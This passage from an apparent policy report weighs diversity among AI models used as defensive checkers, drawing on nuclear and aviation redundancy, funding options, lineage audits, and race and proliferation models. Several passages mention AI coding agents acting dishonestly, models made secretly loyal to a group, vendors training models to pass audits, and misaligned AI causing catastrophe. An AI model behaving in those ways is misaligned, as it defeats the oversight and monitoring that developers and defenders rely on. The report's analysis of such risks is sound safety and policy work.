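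In 2024 the three largest suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that UK financial firms named, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that, in British regulators' 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 per cent for those they built. Many firms may therefore be unable to tell whether two of their suppliers use the same model.

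Firms expect the problem to grow. Forty per cent rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expect it to be one in one to three years. Garvey and colleagues found that 43 per cent of regulators worry about concentration, compared with 28 per cent of firms.

The UK Treasury has placed the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under direct oversight because so much of the financial system relies on them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Together with industry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also run a consortium whose members are studying the concentration of model providers, according to regalert.today.

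Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the ECB recommends financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. A fallback would help a bank if its supplier's service failed, but not if its fraud model kept running and missed a new kind of fraud.

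## Who would pay for diversity, or require it?

A company that buys a second checker pays its full cost, but much of the harm the checker might prevent would fall on other people. Suppose a second, weaker checker costs a company $500,000 a year, including the staff to run it. It reduces the company's own expected losses by $300,000 a year and other people's by $600,000, because customers and trading partners also suffer when many companies' defences fail together. The total benefit is $900,000 a year, but the company will not buy the checker because its own share of the benefit is less than the cost. A payment to the company of just over $200,000 a year would make the checker worth buying.

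Some defensive work is a public good, meaning it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. When someone finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used open-source program, the fix protects every user who installs it, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. One payer is enough for this kind of work, but each company has to run its own second checker on live traffic.

The nuclear power and aviation industries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and says engineers use more of it as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow.

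### Nuclear power

A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions and stops the chain reaction, usually by inserting control rods. Plants have several copies of the system in case one breaks, but a single software error could disable them all. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a way to look for such weaknesses.

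The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures should not spread to other equipment. Two programs on the same computer rarely count as separate blocks, because an error in one can corrupt the other. The analyst then compares the blocks on six kinds of diversity and assumes that blocks that are too alike will fail together. Finally, the analyst works out whether the rest of the plant could still keep any release of radiation within set limits.

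| Kind of diversity | Strongest form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron injection | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
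| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | The same quantity, measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

For equipment diversity, two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above one design made by two manufacturers. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Similarly, two security vendors can build products on the same open-weight model. Hiring a second company with little nuclear experience may guarantee diversity, but it may also introduce many basic errors.

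The method produces a documented argument instead of a score. A non-digital system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems from different manufacturers count only if they also differ in software, or in both function and signals. The NRC later published a way to score diversity. However, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its current guidance for staff who review digital systems, warns that the scoring method has no benchmark and should not be the only justification.

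Under that guidance, reviewers can accept diversity within a digital system if each part can perform the safety function alone. The parts must not depend on common components or share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could disable the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect both. An applicant can avoid the need for diversity by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible only for very simple devices, so a language model could not qualify.

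Companies do not have to follow the guidance, but they must justify any alternative. The underlying policy has also become more flexible. From 1993 the NRC required a diverse backup wherever a shared software failure could disable a safety function. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk to justify having no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed in 2023, with some changes. The NRC now requires a diverse backup only if the failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The backup can be manual if operators would have time to act.

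The industry had pressed for this change. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) argued that compulsory diversity adds cost and complexity. Campbell was writing on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association whose members would pay for the extra equipment. The paper also cited research on events at nuclear plants, which found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributing factor. If two systems follow the same mistaken requirements, both will do the wrong thing. Similarly, two AI checkers with the same faulty definition of a threat will miss the same attacks, however different their training.

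### What nuclear diversity cost

The best cost figures concern a binding 1984 rule on cases in which an expected disturbance, such as a turbine stopping, coincides with a failure to shut down the reactor. The rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that starts the emergency supply of cooling water. This equipment must differ from the shutdown system from the sensor's output to the device that acts.

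NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) put the cost of designing, installing and maintaining the required equipment at $142 million for 102 plants, or about $1.4 million each. The NRC had expected plant shutdowns caused by false alarms from the new equipment to cost another $212 million. These shutdowns cost $24 million, so the total was $166 million instead of $354 million. The review valued the reduction in accident risk at about $1.5 billion over 30 years.

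This looks like a very good bargain, but the $142 million is the original estimate, not a measurement of what the plants spent. Much of the benefit came from a separate effort that cut automatic shutdowns from about four per reactor each year to one every two years, which gave the shutdown system fewer occasions to fail. For an AI checker, the more useful lesson may be that false alarms were expected to cost more than the equipment.

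Replacing a whole digital safety system costs far more. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes an upgrade at one US plant that took more than ten years and cost more than $200 million, though diversity accounted for only part of that. It also reports that concern about shared software failures has led some operators to put off digital upgrades and maintain their old analogue equipment at high cost. A strict diversity rule for AI could likewise keep a hospital or power company on outdated defences while it looked for a second supplier that would satisfy the regulator.

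### Flight-control computers

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the wings and tail. Airbus uses two types of computer for this, according to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006). On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors, software and code-generation tools. The secondary computers also do less, which makes them simpler and more robust.

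Each computer has two channels with different software, one to issue commands and the other to monitor them. If their results differ significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The A340-600 has four computers that can control its pitch, and any one of them is enough.

The difference between the two types has helped at least twice in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type, because a batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340 flight, a fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers. In both cases, the other type was still available.

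Aviation rules did not clearly require this arrangement. They required manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures were extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer whose design tolerated errors could do less work to prove that each part was free of them, but Airbus made its design tolerate errors and also did the work to prove that its parts had none.

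Airbus also found that using separate teams no longer produced enough diversity on its own. Fewer companies were making electronic components, so two teams choosing independently would increasingly pick some of the same components. The teams therefore began agreeing in advance to use different ones.

Boeing first assigned three teams at its supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write separate programs for the 777's three main flight computers. The teams' repeated requests for Boeing to clarify its specifications slowed the work. Boeing eventually had one team write a single program for all three computers. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) attributes this account to an unnamed source close to GEC-Avionics. Boeing kept the hardware diverse, with three different sets of microprocessors in each computer, according to FlightGlobal. Even in a safety-critical industry, a manufacturer can give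 up the more expensive kind of diversity when a project runs late.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactors and aircraft mainly need protection from accidents, but AI checkers also face attackers who study them. Heat can disable one type of flight computer and leave the other working, but an attacker who gets past one checker can keep trying until something gets past the second.

A simple backup is also much more useful in a reactor or an aircraft than in a defensive AI system. Inserting control rods does not require an advanced computer, and Airbus's secondary computers can fly the aircraft, though with fewer functions. A simpler AI checker, however, may be unable to recognise a subtle flaw.

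Airbus's teams can compare lists of components, but an AI buyer rarely sees a model's training data. Models also change every few months, so if a regulator took years to approve a pair of checkers, the pair would be out of use by the time it was approved.

A nuclear plant needs a licence and an aircraft type needs certification, so regulators can make diversity a condition of approval. Most companies that use AI for defence need no such approval. In banking, energy and other regulated industries, existing regulators could require diversity. Elsewhere, someone would have to pay companies to adopt diverse checkers, or legislators would have to pass a new law.

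### Who might pay

Defence and research agencies have already paid for some of this work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes for securing open-source software, which is clearly a public good. That is about a fifth of the NRC's estimate for its 1984 rule, before allowing for inflation. But the contest rewarded each system for its own performance, not for finding what the others missed. A future contest could pay extra for flaws that only one system found, which would make a weaker but unusual system worth building. Prizes also fund development but not operation, and a company that runs two checkers has to pay for both every year.

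Governments can help keep several developers in business through ordinary purchasing. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such contracts add redundancy only if the department has different models check the same material.

Public money can also help create new models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. The following month, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a language model with openly documented training data. Defenders can check what these models were built from far more easily than they can with commercial models. But the open models may still share commercial models' blind spots, and they are likely to be weaker than the best closed models.

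Philanthropists could pay to measure which models miss the same threats, though they could not pay for a second checker at every company. Running ten models five times each on 5,000 known threats would take 250,000 checks. At 50 cents a check, that would cost $125,000, plus the cost of assembling the threats. No single vendor has much reason to publish such results, especially if they show that adding a rival's product to its own would help only slightly.

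Insurers have a more direct financial interest. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim each year. Its expected claims are $20 million a year whether or not the companies fail together. If their failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $100 million. If they all rely on one checker and fail together, the insurer faces a $2 billion bill one year in 100, and it must hold or borrow enough capital to pay it. It could therefore profit by charging less to companies with unusual checkers. But it could also exclude shared failures from its policies, leaving the companies with the loss. And it has no reason to count harm to people it does not insure.

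AI developers could pay for checks on their own systems. A developer whose agents write most of its code has a strong interest in catching a dishonest agent, and a rival's model might catch dishonesty that its own model would let pass. The main obstacle is that this code is confidential. Developers are less suited to funding diversity among their customers. Several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave free credits to teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, but a company that gives credits only for its own model encourages customers to depend on it. A shared fund that let each defender choose a second developer's model would avoid this.

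### Comparing the instruments

The example at the start of this section can be extended to compare what governments might do. Suppose 1,000 companies run critical infrastructure, 50 government agencies buy checkers, and 30 developers supply them. The costs below are illustrative.

| Instrument | Yearly cost | How to comply in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | $200 million from taxpayers, at $200,000 per company | Claim the money for a renamed copy of the first model |
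| Purchasing rule for agencies | $25 million from agency budgets, at $500,000 each | Buy from two vendors that use the same base model |
| Mandate for critical infrastructure | $500 million from the companies, which avoid $300 million of their own losses | Install a different model but set its threshold so high that it never raises an alarm |
| Disclosure of lineage | $15 million from developers, at $500,000 each for records and audits | Name the base model but omit training on a rival's outputs |

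The subsidy and the mandate would each lead to 1,000 checkers at a total cost of $500 million. Taxpayers would cover the part of the cost that companies would not recover under the subsidy, whereas under the mandate companies would bear that part themselves and try to pass it on to customers. Some of the subsidy would go to companies that would have bought a second checker anyway, and a mandate would force some companies to buy one that does little good. The NRC has moved towards judging each case by its risk, which suggests limiting any mandate to systems whose shared failure would do serious harm.

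A purchasing rule is easier to introduce because a government only has to change its own contracts. If large vendors had to document what their models were derived from to sell to agencies, they could give the same documents to other customers at little extra cost.

Disclosure is the cheapest of the four and does not fund any checkers, but the other three depend on it. If all 1,000 second checkers were renamed copies of the first, the whole $500 million would be wasted.

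Regulators could also copy the incentive in aviation by asking for less evidence about each checker when a company uses two diverse ones. This would cost the government almost nothing. The incentive would be dangerous if the two checkers were not really diverse, because the company would have two copies of a checker that nobody had examined thoroughly.

### Catching models that differ only in name

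A useful disclosure would identify a checker's base model, any models whose outputs its developer used for training, and the main suppliers of its fine-tuning data. It should also list shared parts outside the model, such as the software that prepares inputs for both checkers, since the NRC's guidance treats shared tools as a possible common cause of failure. Developers could give these details to an auditor who compares the records of both suppliers. This would protect trade secrets and avoid publishing a list of products that attackers could defeat with one method.

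Records can be incomplete, and a developer may not know that text from the web came from a rival's model. An auditor should therefore also test the checkers on threats that neither vendor has seen. Suppose the first checker misses 100 of 2,000 threats, then catches 20 of those 100 when run again. A second checker that catches 50 of them adds much more than a rerun would, but if it catches only about 20, the buyer may have paid for the same model twice.

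The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that flagged half of all inputs at random would catch about 50 of the 100 misses too. The auditor should test the checkers at the thresholds the company actually uses, which would reveal whether the second checker never raises an alarm. The threats would have to change each year, or vendors could train their models to pass the test.

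## Does keeping many frontier developers raise the risk of racing and proliferation?

Every frontier developer that stays in business gives defenders another model to check with. It is also another competitor, which may push all developers to neglect safety to keep up (racing), and another source from which dangerous models or knowledge can spread (proliferation). A government that funds extra developers for diversity needs to know how much they increase these risks.

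### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

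Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth se. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

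The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and with five, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little, bitter rivals (µ = 1, e = 1) | Skill matters more, milder rivalry (µ = 6, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50%, then 80% | 0%, then 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67%, then 83% | 2.1%, then 0.5% |
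| Everyone's skill | 67%, then 83% | 8.1%, then 18.7% |

Extra teams reduce the danger in only one of these cases, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up is usually closer in a larger field. In this model, the danger is never higher when teams lack information about skill than when they have it.

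The model makes strong assumptions. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and no regulator intervenes. The model also leaves out the main benefit of having several developers, which is that one company's AI might catch another company's AI misbehaving.

### Does knowing about rivals always make things worse?

The result about knowledge changes when developers can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will notice its restraint and match it. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

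Secrecy may calm a race among teams that cannot respond to each other, but the same economists found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a practical concern for any agreement to slow down if Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are as far ahead as Axios reported.

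### Does the number of developers matter?

Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has worked on two models with opposite results on this question. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources and race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

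In the other model, from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. The benefit of being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner among more competitors. The most reckless developer still faces all of the extra risk it creates, however many competitors it has. Two developers are therefore the worst case, if developers value winning less than avoiding catastrophe.

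The difference matters for anyone who would keep a second developer in business but not a fifth. In Polborn's model, going from one developer to two raises the risk, and further competitors may reverse some of that increase.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the view that having more developers increases the risk. In Gan's model, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to reproduce the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

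If one rule set the best common pace for all three labs, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent, far below the figure for two labs that race. But the labs would take 69 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses top experts, compared with 18 months when racing. A rule that could delay them by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent, only slightly lower than if one lab were removed. The case for keeping several developers under a common rule therefore depends on whether the rule can last for years.

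No such rule exists yet. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rivals voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies, which would also leave defenders with fewer models. That month six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

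### The case against a single project

Merging the Western developers would end most of the racing between them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure.

A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems. Someone inside could also more easily make its models secretly loyal to a person or group, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI improved fast enough.

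The biggest loss for defenders under a single project would be outside checks. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 to look for problems their own tests may have missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's tests found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models. Without a rival's model for comparison, a single project could miss such a gap. It could set up a second safety team, but the same managers would oversee both teams and could close one of them.

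It is also unclear whether merging into one project would slow the race. Pooling all Western computing power could speed up development. That might still improve safety if it gave the United States a long enough lead over China to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise its efforts in response, and American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

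Some critics think Hadshar and Davidson underestimate how much a merger would slow progress by adding bureaucracy and removing competing ideas. Anyone who thinks safety research mainly needs more time would see this slowdown as an advantage of the merger.

Critics also object that every project is another chance to build a misaligned AI. If five projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 5 per cent. This is awkward for advocates of diversity, because independence makes it less likely that every model is dangerous but more likely that at least one is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about "global Russian roulette", in which rival powers each accept some risk of losing control.

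Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. At that level, a dictatorship can look like the greater danger. Someone who accepted Gan's estimate of 75 per cent would worry much more about racing.

### Theft and release

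Proliferation would be a problem even if no developer were rushing. Suppose five developers each face an independent 2 per cent chance per year of having their best model's weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then almost 10 per cent a year. Merging the five into one project would lower that risk unless the project's importance attracted attacks that made a theft nearly five times as likely as at a single developer.

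Hadshar and Davidson think that a merged project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. It would probably do more to stop ordinary criminals than China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to launch one. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several companies, which would reduce the risk without a merger.

A developer can also release its weights deliberately. A single release makes the model available to everyone and cannot be undone. A company that cannot match the leaders may see release as its best way to attract users, so keeping weaker developers in business could make releases more common.

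Openness can reduce racing but worsen proliferation. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would get the findings too.

### Distillation and the American advisory

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

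According to the advisory, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later.

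If the agencies are broadly right, having several American developers makes distillation harder to stop. The Chinese companies could take the best features of each model, and no single developer could see the whole campaign. The agencies therefore want developers to share what they detect. A single project would see all the requests, but it would still have to restrict its customers or accept some copying. Distillation also adds competitors without adding much diversity, because a distilled model can inherit its teacher's mistakes.

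One of the proposed remedies could hurt defenders. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company that has just bought a second model to scan all its code might look similar. If the developer mistook the company for a distiller, the second model could become less reliable at checking code without the company knowing.

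### Two laboratories and one secret

The best recent evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from cryptography, and it supports both sides. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are keeping their methods secret and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

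The case for fewer developers is that each company holding secrets that could do great harm adds another set of staff and computers from which they could leak, and two companies now hold such secrets. If each developer that makes such a discovery has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that nothing leaks is 90 per cent with two developers and 74 per cent with six. But the episode suggests that secrecy at one company would not have contained the danger for long, since another laboratory was able to make discoveries of the same kind.

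However, two fierce rivals agreed on what to withhold, tightened security around their strongest models, and brought forward their own move to safer cryptography to the first half of 2027. The second discovery was itself useful because it showed that the first was not a fluke and that others might soon repeat it. A lone project that had found the weaknesses might have thought it had more time.

Both readings have limits. In their joint statement, the companies did not disclose whether they found the same weaknesses or exactly when they found them, so outsiders cannot tell how close together the discoveries were. Cooperation was also easier in this case because keeping the secret did not set either company back in the race, both companies depend on the cryptography in question, and the government was involved from early on. It would be much harder for them to agree to delay a profitable model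 or to bring in a foreign rival.

### Diversity with fewer racers

A single project could train several models from separate starting points. This would keep some technical diversity, but with a fixed supply of chips, two separately pretrained models would each get half the computing power. The models would probably also share data, tools and security, and one dishonest insider might gain access to all of them. Teams within the project could still race each other.

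Hadshar and Davidson suggest a cheaper arrangement in which a central project only pretrains models and tests their safety. It would then share models close to its best with many companies, which would fine-tune and sell them. This would spread commercial power, but the products available to defenders would share one base model's blind spots. Defenders who want independent checkers would need the project to maintain at least two base models.

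Defenders could also rely on developers that stay behind the frontier. These developers provide models with separate ancestry without competing for first place, but their models will miss more of the difficult threats. The developers may also not want to stay behind. In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader may pause but the follower always races to catch up. Players behaved somewhat similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where they chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds.

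A public developer with a duty to be cautious would have less reason to catch up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that such a developer can make the whole race safer in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by being more careful. Switzerland's publicly funded model is a step in this direction. Taxpayers pay for a public developer, though, and a future government could change its instructions.

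Trailing companies could also buy the weights of the leader's older models. Hadshar and Davidson propose requiring a dominant project to sell models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would limit the leader's advantage, but the buyers' models would all descend from the leader's, and each sale would create another copy that could be stolen.

Specialist developers add the least to the race, because a company that builds a malware classifier is not competing to build AGI. But its product covers only a narrow area and cannot judge whether a general-purpose model is pursuing a hidden aim. Specialist models that find software flaws for defenders also carry a proliferation risk, because a thief could use a small stolen model to find flaws to attack, and could run it on much cheaper hardware than a frontier model needs.
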